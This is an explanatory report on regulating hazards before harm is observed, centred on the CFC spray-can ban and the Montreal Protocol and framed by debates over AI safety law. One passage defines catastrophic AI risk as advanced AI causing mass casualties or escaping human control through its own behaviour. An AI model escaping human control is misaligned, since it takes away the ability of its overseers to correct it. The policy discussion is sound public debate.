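# Regulating hazards before observed harm: ozone, recombinant DNA, nuclear reactors, Y2K and the case of AI

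## What does it mean to regulate a hazard before harm is observed?

Precautionary regulation means making rules against a danger before anyone has recorded the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Governments mostly make safety rules after an accident, and a good deal of safety law can be traced to particular disasters.

In four well-known cases, governments acted before anyone had observed the harm they feared. In the 1970s and 1980s they restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. From the 1950s the United States licensed nuclear power plants under safety rules written before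 any serious accident at such a plant. In the 1990s governments paid to repair computers that stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, a fault known as Y2K. In all four cases, officials relied on theories, calculations, tests and expert opinion.

That is puzzling, because safety rules usually follow harm. The IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, an overview from the United Nations shipping agency, reports that governments adopted the first treaty on ship safety in 1914 in response to the loss of the Titanic. American drug law has a similar origin. According to the FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, a bill to replace the weak statute of 1906 sat in Congress for five years. Then in 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, made with a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. *Elixirs,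 diluents, and the passage*, a history of the episode, counts 105 deaths. Congress passed the bill the following year. The new law required companies to prove a drug safe before they released it, so from then on officials had to act on every new drug before it caused harm.

Congress also voted on new risk legislation soon after later disasters, namely Three Mile Island, Love Canal, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. However, *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, a statistical study of those votes, found no simple rise in individual representatives' support. In Europe, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collected the histories of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. Effective action often came decades after the first credible warning, and for some hazards more than a century after.

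### Hazards, risks and kinds of evidence

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. A car with worn brakes is a hazard, but the risk is close to zero while the car is parked in a locked garage and considerable when it is driven on a steep road full of traffic.

Incident data are records of harm that has already happened, such as deaths, injuries, accidents or measured damage. For a car's brakes, these are police records of crashes. Mechanism evidence is evidence that each step in a causal chain leading to harm works as claimed, even if nobody has seen the harm itself. For example, before any crash, a mechanic can measure the brake pads and find them nearly gone. Engineers have shown that pads in that state lose their grip, and a car with less grip takes longer to stop.

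A projection is an estimate of future harm calculated from a model and stated assumptions. For example, if a car is driven 200 miles a week and its brake pads keep wearing at the present rate, they will be down to bare metal by March. A demonstration is a test that makes a fault appear under controlled conditions before it causes harm in use, as when a garage spins a car's wheels on rollers and the brakes fail to hold them. A worst-case experiment tests the conditions most likely to produce the feared outcome, so a negative result puts an upper limit on how bad the hazard can be. If a fully loaded car can stop on the steepest wet hill in the district, its owner can worry less about braking on flat roads.

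Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. A causal chain can have a missing link, or some other process may cancel the effect. A projection is only as good as its assumptions. A demonstration shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will. Incident data, which seem the most solid, come late and exist only where somebody collects them. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) criticize this gap in collection and call for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking the harms of artificial intelligence (AI).

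Writers on AI also disagree about what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "incidents" and potential harms "hazards". It defines a hazard, in wording reproduced by the British trade association techUK, as something that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A near miss is useful evidence, but it belongs with mechanism evidence because several steps towards harm have occurred and the last has not.

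An evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before an official may or will act. A yearly car inspection applies a simple one: a car fails if its brake pads are thinner than the legal minimum, whether or not it has crashed. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the 2001 volume, lists several standards in descending order, from proof beyond all reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, through the balance of evidence and reasonable grounds for concern, down to a scientific suspicion of risk. Under a Swedish chemicals law of 1973, regulators could restrict a substance on scientific suspicion of risk, while a manufacturer who wanted to show that it was safe had to do so beyond reasonable doubt.

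How much evidence to require before regulating depends partly on whether one would rather risk a false alarm or a missed hazard. Scientists commonly guard against false alarms by accepting an effect as real only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. When measurements are few and nature is variable, this practice misses real effects, and the European Environment Agency argues that it is poor public policy where the missed effect is a disaster. However, the agency's examples are mostly hazards that turned out to be real, which makes missed warnings look like the worse error.

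No evidentiary standard helps when people do not know what the possible outcomes are. The agency calls this ignorance. It distinguishes ignorance from risk in the strict sense, where people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, and from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. CFCs were a case of ignorance for decades. Until 1974, when two chemists proposed a mechanism by which the gases could destroy ozone, no regulator could have demanded evidence about it, because the possibility had not occurred to anyone. A first warning ends the ignorance, but it seldom gives people a sound basis for assigning probabilities.

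### Three meanings of "before harm"

People use the phrase "before harm" for situations that differ a good deal.

In the clearest cases, no harm has occurred yet. When the NIH issued its guidelines, nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism, and the general computer breakdown feared for January 2000 could not have happened in 1998. A record without harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch. If every launch has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of nine successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 28%. Nine successful flights alone therefore could not rule out a failure rate of one in four launches.

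Sometimes, though, the harm has already begun and nobody can detect it yet. The cancer that asbestos causes appears decades after a worker breathes the dust, and Harremoës and colleagues describe a "pipeline" of deaths that no later ban could stop. Antarctic measurements published in 1985 revealed a decline in spring ozone that had started in the 1970s, so some damage was probably under way when the United States banned most CFC spray cans. Detection also depends on whether anybody is looking. British officials reassured the public about BSE, or "mad cow disease", by pointing to an absence of evidence when, according to the European Environment Agency, no one was looking for any. The agency calls this mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Vets identified the disease in 1986, but research on whether cows pass it to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed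 that they do.

"Before harm is observed" can also mean that people have seen smaller or similar harms but not the feared one. Doctors had reported radiation injuries as early as 1896, and by the 1950s the effects of radiation in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were widely known. But nobody had seen a power reactor lose its radioactive contents over a populated area. Y2K fits this meaning as well as the first, because programs that handled future dates were already making mistakes in the 1990s. In such cases, people disagree about whether they can infer anything reliable about the large harm from the small one.

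Action on a hazard can also change from precaution to prevention as knowledge accumulates. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), a network of researchers and health advocates, define precaution as action on a suspected hazard and prevention as action on a known one. Restricting asbestos would have been precaution in the 1930s but was prevention by the 1990s.

### The four cases and their dates

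| Case | Feared harm | First warning | First major official action | First confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Loss of ozone, more ultraviolet light at ground level, more skin cancer | 1974 | 1978: US ban on most CFC spray cans (the Montreal Protocol, a treaty, followed in 1987) | 1985: scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| Recombinant DNA | A dangerous new organism escapes from a laboratory | 1973–74 | June 1976: NIH guidelines | None on record |
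| Nuclear reactors | An accident spreads radioactive material over a populated area | Late 1940s | 1954: US law allows private reactors under federal licence | 1957: fire at Windscale, a British military reactor; 1979: Three Mile Island, a US commercial plant |
| Y2K | Computers misread the year 2000 and essential services fail | Early 1970s | Mid-1990s: government repair programmes | Scattered faults before and after 1 January 2000; no general breakdown |

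Several of these dates depend on what counts as harm. For CFCs, the date is 1985 if the harm is lost ozone. If the harm is illness, the date changes and may never be exact, because doctors cannot tell which skin cancers the extra ultraviolet light caused. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, who had led the team that reported the ozone hole, could still hope after the ministerial agreement of March 1989 that the affair would end with no one "dead or harmed". Twelve years later, the preface to Harremoës and colleagues' volume contained a forecast of some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next half-century. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the report of the ozone hole, so of the two CFC measures, only the spray-can ban came before any measured loss. People still dispute whether the lack of serious Y2K failures in January 2000 showed that the repairs had worked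 or that the danger had been small. The European Environment Agency thought the case worth studying as a possible false alarm, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

The official actions also differ in kind. The spray-can ban took a product off the market, and the Montreal Protocol bound states to cut production. The NIH guidelines were conditions of NIH funding and did not cover private laboratories, though some towns went further. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in February 1977 after months of public hearings. For reactors, the government had held a monopoly on the fuel. When Congress opened the field to private firms in 1954, a company needed permission before it could build anything, so officials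 had to decide what "safe enough" meant with no commercial plant in operation. The Y2K effort consisted mostly of repairs, with governments fixing their own systems and pressing others to do the same. A comparison of the four has to allow for these differences, because evidence good enough to justify a condition on a grant may not be good enough to justify banning a product.

These histories now come up in arguments about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control, through misuse or its own behaviour. Some officials and researchers want observed harm, or something close to it, before governments make binding rules. Casper and colleagues quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. They also quote members of Congress who opposed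 the bill because they saw little scientific evidence of such harm. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by a chartered engineer, prof serious (2026), argues that governments should watch closely and move fast once evidence of harm appears, but not write rules for speculative harms. Others reply that governments have not always held to that standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts theory and modelling as evidence, and notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, studied nuclear technology and genetic engineering largely because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI, and found neither a perfect match. White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*,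 reported in September 2026 that American policymakers and AI companies remained divided over how to respond to safety concerns.

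## Why did the United States ban CFC spray cans in 1978 without any measured ozone loss?

In March 1978 three American agencies ordered companies to stop using CFCs in most spray cans. Nobody had measured any ozone loss from these gases, and officials did not expect anyone to for years. They relied on a chemical mechanism that scientists had partly confirmed, and on projections of the damage it would do. They also judged that people could easily do without the product.

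### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs sold well because they hardly react with anything. Researchers at General Motors invented them in the early 1930s to replace refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive or poisonous. In the 1950s a mixture of two of them, CFC-11 and CFC-12, became the standard propellant in spray cans. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever made was still in the air. They wanted to use the gases to trace air movements and saw "no conceivable hazard" in them, as quoted in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

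In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published an account of where the gases finally go. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They accumulate there, and over several years air movements carry them into the stratosphere, the layer that begins 8 to 16 kilometres up and holds most of the atmosphere's ozone. Above about 25 kilometres they meet short-wavelength ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. This light splits the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂):

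Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The stratosphere also contains single oxygen atoms, because ultraviolet light constantly splits oxygen molecules. When the new compound, chlorine monoxide (ClO), meets one of them, the chlorine comes free again:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free to react with another ozone molecule. One estimate at the time was that a single chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules before the chain stops, which happens when the chlorine ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, and drifts back down. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone and natural reactions destroy it, so the total normally stays in balance. Extra chlorine speeds up the destruction, and the balance settles at a lower level of ozone.

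### Which steps had scientists checked?

Scientists could assess the CFC hypothesis quickly because they had already been studying a similar one. In the early 1970s they had found that nitrogen oxides from high-flying supersonic aircraft might destroy ozone, and the US Department of Transportation had spent more than $20 million studying the question. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), which two White House councils set up in January 1975, used the models and measurements from that work. Schulz (1975), a legal analysis published soon afterwards in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, examined which steps in the hypothesis had support from atmospheric evidence and which had only laboratory support.

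| Step | Evidence by mid-1975 |
|---|---|
| CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere | Measured: the amount in the air roughly matched all that the world had released |
| They reach the stratosphere | Measured: instruments had detected CFC-11 there |
| Ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine | Laboratory experiments only |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction | Laboratory experiments only; nobody had measured Cl or ClO in the stratosphere |
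| The total amount of ozone falls | Model calculations only |
| More ultraviolet light reaches the ground | Calculated: about 2% more for each 1% of ozone lost |
| More people get skin cancer | Patient records, population studies and animal experiments |

The last step in the argument, from more ultraviolet to more skin cancer, had the longest record of evidence. The milder skin cancers become about twice as common with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator, where sunlight contains more ultraviolet. The task force used this pattern to estimate that each 1% of ozone lost would eventually cause about 6,000 extra cases a year among light-skinned Americans (range 2,100 to 15,000). There were then about 300,000 cases a year, about 1% of them fatal. The evidence on melanoma, which is far more often fatal, was much weaker.

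The middle steps of the argument were the least certain. Chemists had observed both reactions in the laboratory, but had only inferred that they ran at the expected speed 40 kilometres up. The task force thought this inference was reasonable because the same models correctly described the substances that scientists could measure. It also named discoveries that would undermine the calculations, such as a natural source of stratospheric chlorine so large that the CFCs would hardly matter, or an unknown process that removed the chlorine. Nobody reported either over the following year.

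### How large was the loss, and why could nobody see it?

The task force wanted a second opinion from the National Academy of Sciences, which was already studying the question. The Academy published two reports on 13 September 1976. The broader one, the National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976), projected that if the world kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, ozone would eventually fall by about 7%, with the true figure fairly certain to lie between 2% and 20%. By the task force's central estimate of skin cancer cases per percent of ozone lost, a 7% loss would mean at least 42,000 extra cases of the milder skin cancers in the United States each year.

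*Fluorocarbons*, Hoffmann and Klauder's environmental impact statement for the FDA on the ban, explains where the range came from. The Academy's scientists allowed for errors by a factor of 1.05 in the figures for CFC releases, 1.7 in the movement of gases through the atmosphere and 2.5 in the chemistry. If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.9 in either direction. Applying that factor to the unrounded central estimate of 7.5% gives roughly 2.6% to 22%, close to the published range. The Academy warned that this range did not cover mistakes in the basis of the calculation, such as an important reaction that nobody had recognised. The Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985, came from reactions that these models lacked.

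CFCs were projected to have reduced ozone by only about 0.5% by 1976. Natural variation could move it by 5% either way, according to an account of the Academy's findings in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Averaging over many days and places removes some of this variation, but ozone also drifts over decades. Over the northern hemisphere it had apparently risen by 5 to 10% between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by 1 or 2%. The recent fall was larger than the expected effect of CFCs, and nobody could say whether CFCs had contributed to it. The task force concluded that average ozone would have to drop by 5 to 10%, and stay down for several years, before anyone could blame human activity with reasonable confidence.

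Under the Academy's projection, ozone loss would have taken about ninety years to reach 5%. The Academy expected the loss to grow at first by about 0.1 percentage points a year and to reach 3.5%, half its eventual size, after roughly fifty years. If the eventual loss were only 2%, it would never reach 5%, but it would still cause extra skin cancers. The Academy also calculated that if a ban stopped releases early, the loss would keep growing for about a decade, to around one and a half times its size when releases stopped. It would then take another 50 to 75 years to shrink back to its size at the time of the ban.

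Better instruments might have detected the loss much sooner. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate models to estimate when today's satellites, had they existed, could have distinguished human damage from natural variation. The satellites could have done so in 1957 in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone varies little. The main cause that early was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that the 1975 task force also suspected of destroying ozone. But in the usual measure, the total amount of ozone overhead, natural variation between 1950 and 1960 was at least twice as large as the loss at every latitude. Harm to the ozone layer had therefore probably begun well before the ban, but officials in the 1970s could not detect it.

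### From refusal to ban

In November 1974, five months after Molina and Rowland's paper, an environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council made the first request for a ban. It petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household sprays such as cleaners and air fresheners. The Commission put off its answer until the task force had reported.

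In June 1975 the task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". It advised the government to restrict CFC-11 and CFC-12 to uses that did not release them, except for topping up existing refrigerators and air conditioners, unless new evidence removed the concern. The task force said restrictions could take effect by January 1978, but that agencies should start writing them only if the Academy agreed with the assessment.

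The task force also explained why CFCs called for a different kind of decision than hazards with immediate effects. With food poisoning or a faulty machine, officials can see the injuries and act at once. With CFCs, decades would separate cause and effect, so the people who used the sprays would only partly overlap with those who bore the risk. By the time anyone could measure the damage, it would already be large, and it would continue for years after releases stopped. The task force therefore argued that officials should treat probable future effects "as if they were occurring today", once they had reasonable assurance that the effects would come. It asked for a well-founded theory with experimental support, not just an alarming hypothesis.

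Industry accused it of prejudging the question. In July 1975 the Commission rejected the petition by three votes to two, and said the majority was following the task force's advice to wait for the Academy. In its formal notice in August, the Commission added that it could not find an unreasonable risk of injury because the information was insufficient "to determine the correctness of the hypothesis". The FDA, which regulated deodorants and hair sprays, rejected a similar petition for the same reason. Schulz thought the delay made little sense, because the Academy was reviewing existing research and not making new measurements, and suspected a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and others that wanted proof. This criticism has some merit, though the Academy did contribute a careful analysis of the errors and had no regulatory programme of its own to defend.

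Both sides could find support in the Academy's September 1976 report. The Academy concluded that regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time", but that the decision could wait up to two years while measurements improved. It estimated that delaying a halving of CFC use from 1977 to 1979 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%, and might cause fewer than five additional deaths a year, more than a century later.

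On 12 October 1976, a month after the Academy's report, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that they would phase out non-essential uses. They accepted that further study would help, but found the delay unwarranted given "the negligible benefit" of sprays that were mostly a convenience. The task force described an immediate start on rule-making as "not inconsistent" with the Academy's advice, which was fair because rules take time to write. The first stage of the ban took effect on 15 October 1978, just over two years after the report. The agencies had new measurements in the meantime and could have changed course before the final order.

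The outlook worsened in 1977, when a direct measurement showed that an important reaction, between nitric oxide and a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, ran almost thirty times faster than chemists had assumed. NASA's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from 5–9% in March of that year to 10.8–16.5% by September. In 1982, another Academy review lowered the figure to 5–7%. The central estimate kept changing, but all these estimates fell within the Academy's first range of 2–20%.

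On 22 November 1976 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reversed its 1975 refusal. It announced that CFC propellants appeared to present "an unreasonable risk of injury" by destroying ozone, and told its staff to prepare a ban. No one had observed any loss of ozone in the sixteen months since the refusal, and the central projection of the eventual loss was still about 7%, the same as the task force's. But the Academy had now confirmed the task force's assessment, which removed the Commission's stated reason for waiting. The Commission was also no longer acting alone. The FDA and EPA had already committed themselves, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 gave the EPA power over uses of CFCs that no agency had been able to regulate. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the refusal in 1975, so one more vote would have been enough to reverse it.

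The Commission applied the same legal test both times. It was too unsure of the hypothesis in 1975 to find an unreasonable risk, but in 1976, with the Academy supporting the hypothesis, it provisionally found one based on a mechanism and a projection.

### "Non-essential" uses and the cost of the ban

The agencies called a use of CFCs non-essential if people could manage without the CFCs. Hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants made up about three-quarters of American propellant emissions, and CFCs had substitutes in all of them. Hydrocarbon gases were cheaper than CFCs but burned easily. Compressed gases such as carbon dioxide lost pressure as the can emptied, and hand pumps gave a coarser spray. Many deodorants had sold well for years without a spray can. The agencies put off deciding about coolants because manufacturers knew of no good replacement for CFCs in most cooling equipment,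 and home refrigeration accounted for less than 1% of the world's CFC releases.

The distinction also shifted the burden of proof. For pesticide sprays, the EPA announced that it would presume against CFCs unless a company showed they were essential to the product's safety or effectiveness. Exemptions in the final rules included some asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and certain insecticides.

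When the three agencies published a joint proposal in May 1977, the CPSC included the EPA's economic estimates. The aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. The net effect would be between a cost of $209 million a year and a gain of $71 million. These figures look small beside the industry's earlier claim that more than a million jobs had some connection with CFCs. Most of those jobs didn't involve spray cans, and only about 4,000 were in making the gases.

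American aerosol makers were using much less CFC even before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that CFC releases from American aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Hoffmann and Klauder attributed the fall to public worry about the gases and an industry advertising campaign for alternatives. Oregon and Minnesota had also passed their own bans. The shrinking market probably made the federal rule easier to accept, and it meant that companies had already tried the substitutes on customers.

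The rule required companies to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and stop shipping the cans between states by 15 April 1979. Shops could sell their remaining stock. American spray cans had produced about 30% of the world's emissions of CFCs and related gases in 1973. If eventual ozone loss is proportional to emissions, eliminating the spray-can emissions would have cut the Academy's projected 7% loss only to about 5%.

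### The law on acting before proof

American judges had not always let regulators act on a risk of future harm, and in 1975 Schulz doubted that a CFC ban would survive in court. One reason was *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol because several studies together made a plausible but not conclusive case that it would poison people in cities. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the order down. The majority reasoned that scientific conclusions "demanded proof by events recorded and observed", so the only convincing proof of potential harm was harm that had already occurred, a standard that no CFC rule could have met.

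The court withdrew the opinion, and in March 1976 its full bench upheld the lead rules by five votes to four. The law allowed the EPA to act against fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The majority reasoned that a danger is a threat of harm, so the agency could act before any harm occurred. It could act on a lower probability of harm when the possible harm was greater. Where the science was unsettled, the court would not demand rigorous proof of every step from cause to effect. The ruling came between the Commission's refusal and its change of mind. The Commission's announcement does not mention the ruling, but all three agencies could now expect courts to be more sympathetic.

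Congress then wrote a similar standard into law specifically for ozone in the Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977. The head of the EPA must regulate any substance or activity that in his judgement "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This is a statutory trigger, a clause that obliges an agency to regulate once it has made a stated finding. The evidentiary standard is low, because the official needs only reasonable grounds to anticipate both the effect and the danger from it. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, trace the wording to a House bill of 1975, so Congress had begun work on it before the *Ethyl* ruling.

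The agencies issued the spray-can ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act and the older food and drug law, not under this clause, which mattered for the remaining uses of CFCs. In October 1980 the EPA acknowledged the danger and gave notice that it was considering a freeze on production, but the agency's next head, appointed by President Reagan, had little interest in continuing. Two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the duty to regulate and leave only research. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA for not following up its own finding. Pielke and Betsill argue that the lawsuit and its settlement brought the United States back into the international negotiations.

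### Why Britain, France and Japan waited

Other governments had access to the same science. American officials met foreign counterparts in Washington in April 1977 and invited western European countries and Japan to another meeting in Bonn in December 1978. Yet Resources described most European governments and Japan as more cautious about regulation, and Pielke and Betsill mention Britain and France in particular.

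The European Commission (1980) listed three British models that predicted ozone losses of 11%, 13% and 16%, almost exactly NASA's range, but the paper emphasized the uncertainties. One of the models gave anything from 6% to 22%, depending on how fast gases were assumed to move upwards, and a British government report held that other human emissions, such as carbon dioxide, would appreciably slow the loss. American agencies knew of comparable doubts and concluded that even the low end of the range was bad enough to justify giving up a convenience.

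Commercial interest probably explains part of the difference. Europe made 41% of the world's CFCs and related gases in 1973, nearly as much as the United States, and production of the two main CFCs had been growing faster outside the United States. Public pressure was also stronger in the United States, where customers were already giving up the sprays. Neither factor was decisive everywhere. Sweden, whose chemicals law already let regulators act on scientific suspicion, passed its own spray-can ban in January 1978, and Canada was working towards one. The European Community, which included Britain and France, settled in March 1980 for limiting production capacity and cutting aerosol use by 30% from the 1976 level.

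## What persuaded governments to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987?

The spray-can bans held down CFC use for only a few years. Manufacturers also used CFCs in refrigerators and plastic foam and as solvents, and world consumption was rising again in the early 1980s. Twenty-four countries and the European Community still had no proof that CFCs had destroyed ozone anywhere when they signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty committed them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

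### The order of events

In the early 1980s the danger seemed to be shrinking. The National Academy of Sciences' 1982 estimate of the eventual ozone loss was lower than NASA's of late 1977. But in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US EPA to enforce the ozone clause of the Clean Air Act. According to cabinet papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the suit led a court to order the EPA to publish, by 1 December 1987, a proposed decision on whether the country needed further rules.

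Diplomats had made little progress on limits. In March 1985, delegates from 43 countries met in Vienna to finish a general treaty on the ozone layer. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) recounts that the United States, Canada and several smaller European countries wanted a ban on most CFC sprays, which some of them already had. The European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity, which it already had. Each side was in effect asking the other to adopt its own rules. A ceiling would also have favoured companies with unused capacity, since they could still raise their output.

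The Vienna Convention gave its members a general duty to protect the ozone layer and required them to share data, but it named no chemical and set no limits. At American urging, the conference asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks and aim for a binding agreement on controls in 1987.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The National Academy of Sciences lowers its estimate of the eventual ozone loss |
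| 1984 | The Natural Resources Defense Council sues the EPA |
| March 1985 | Countries adopt the Vienna Convention, without limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1986 | About 150 scientists publish an international assessment of the ozone layer |
| September 1986 | A coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepts international controls |
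| December 1986 | Talks on limits begin |
| June 1987 | President Reagan decides the American position |
| 16 September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| About two weeks later | Scientists flying into the hole report high levels of chlorine |
| 14 March 1988 | The US Senate approves the treaty |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reports ozone losses over populated regions |

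The last two dates come from Levitsky's *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988) and the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The Senate approved the treaty one day before the panel published the first authoritative finding that ozone had declined outside Antarctica.

### What the evidence showed during the talks

Richard Benedick, the career diplomat who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that scientists had measured little damage by 1987. Thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level. Nobody had detected an increase in ultraviolet light at the ground, and the few available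 measurements showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

The papers that Reagan's cabinet received in May 1987 mostly support this account, though they present the ozone trend as less settled. Ground stations in use since 1960 had found no change in ozone. A smaller set of stations and the satellites showed a significant decline, mostly since 1981. Officials could not tell whether the cause was CFCs, a drifting satellite sensor, the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, that year's El Niño or a change in the sun. Interpretations ranged from no visible human effect to a fall two to three times as fast as the theory predicted.

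The models also had known faults. Above 35 kilometres, instruments measured up to 30–50% more ozone than the models predicted. The various models predicted similar losses for the same CFC emissions, and the cabinet's staff counted this in their favour. This agreement was weaker support than it looked, because models built on the same chemistry can all leave out the same reaction.

The case for a treaty rested on projections and on evidence of how CFCs destroy ozone, as it had in 1976. That mechanism had held up through another decade of research, but officials still had no data they could treat as a record of actual harm, except possibly the Antarctic ozone hole.

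### Did the ozone hole break the deadlock?

The British team had measured ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s. By the early 1980s, the amount in September and October was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, though ozone levels recovered each year by the end of spring. No model had predicted such a loss. The team suggested that chlorine was responsible, but other scientists proposed rival explanations.

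The discovery of the ozone hole was less conclusive than some later accounts suggest. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, writes that the May 1985 paper found CFCs "were to blame". But two years after that paper, the cabinet's staff reported that the cause was "not established" and that the observations were consistent with the chlorine hypothesis but did not prove it. David Fahey, who flew on the research aircraft in 1987, recalls in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* (Chemnick, 2022) that countries signed the treaty "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole.

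Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the ozone hole changed minds even though it was still unexplained. People had pictured a slow thinning over many decades, but the hole was a sudden, visible loss that nobody had expected. The timing partly fits, since talks that had stalled in March 1985 succeeded two and a half years later. Militello, however, citing earlier histories, judges that the hole had a negligible effect on the negotiations.

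The ozone hole did not prompt the negotiations, because the Vienna conference had set the 1987 target two months before the British paper appeared. It also does not explain the size of the cuts, since the American estimates of costs and benefits came from models that did not include it. It probably helps to explain the public attention, and it gave officials a reason to doubt that any damage would come slowly. In January 1985, American delegates had described a new theory from Harvard that ozone might collapse once chlorine passed a threshold. European negotiators called this alarmist, a charge that was harder to make after the paper came out in May.

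NASA's satellite software marked very low ozone readings as suspect but kept them, according to NASA scientists who worked on the data. The team had noticed a cluster of these readings over Antarctica in 1984 but had not yet published when the British paper came out. NASA later used the stored readings to map the hole back to 1979. Benedick is therefore only partly right when he also repeats the well-known story that satellites missed the hole because their software automatically rejected any reading far below what the models predicted. The expectation built into the program did delay the discovery, because people tended to treat an extreme value as an instrument error.

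### How economists counted deaths that had not happened

In May 1987 the Council of Economic Advisers, three economists who advise the president, compared the costs and benefits of the proposed treaty. One of the three, Moore (1987), reported the results in a memorandum, *Ozone Background Paper*. A freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075, and a further cut of 30% would prevent another 78,700. Moore valued the benefits of the first step at about $1.3 trillion and put its cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The second step, with benefits of $106 billion, also seemed justified, but by a much smaller margin.

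Moore took the estimate of deaths from an EPA risk assessment. The agency's 1988 analysis, a later version of the same work, explains the method. Analysts projected how much CFC the world would use without a treaty, assuming that use would grow along with income per person until 2050 and then level off. They used a simplified atmospheric model to convert the emissions into ozone loss, and the ozone loss into extra ultraviolet light. They applied estimates of how skin cancer rises with exposure to that light, and multiplied the extra cases by the share that are fatal. They then repeated the calculation with CFC use limited by a treaty. The difference between the two totals was the number of deaths avoided.

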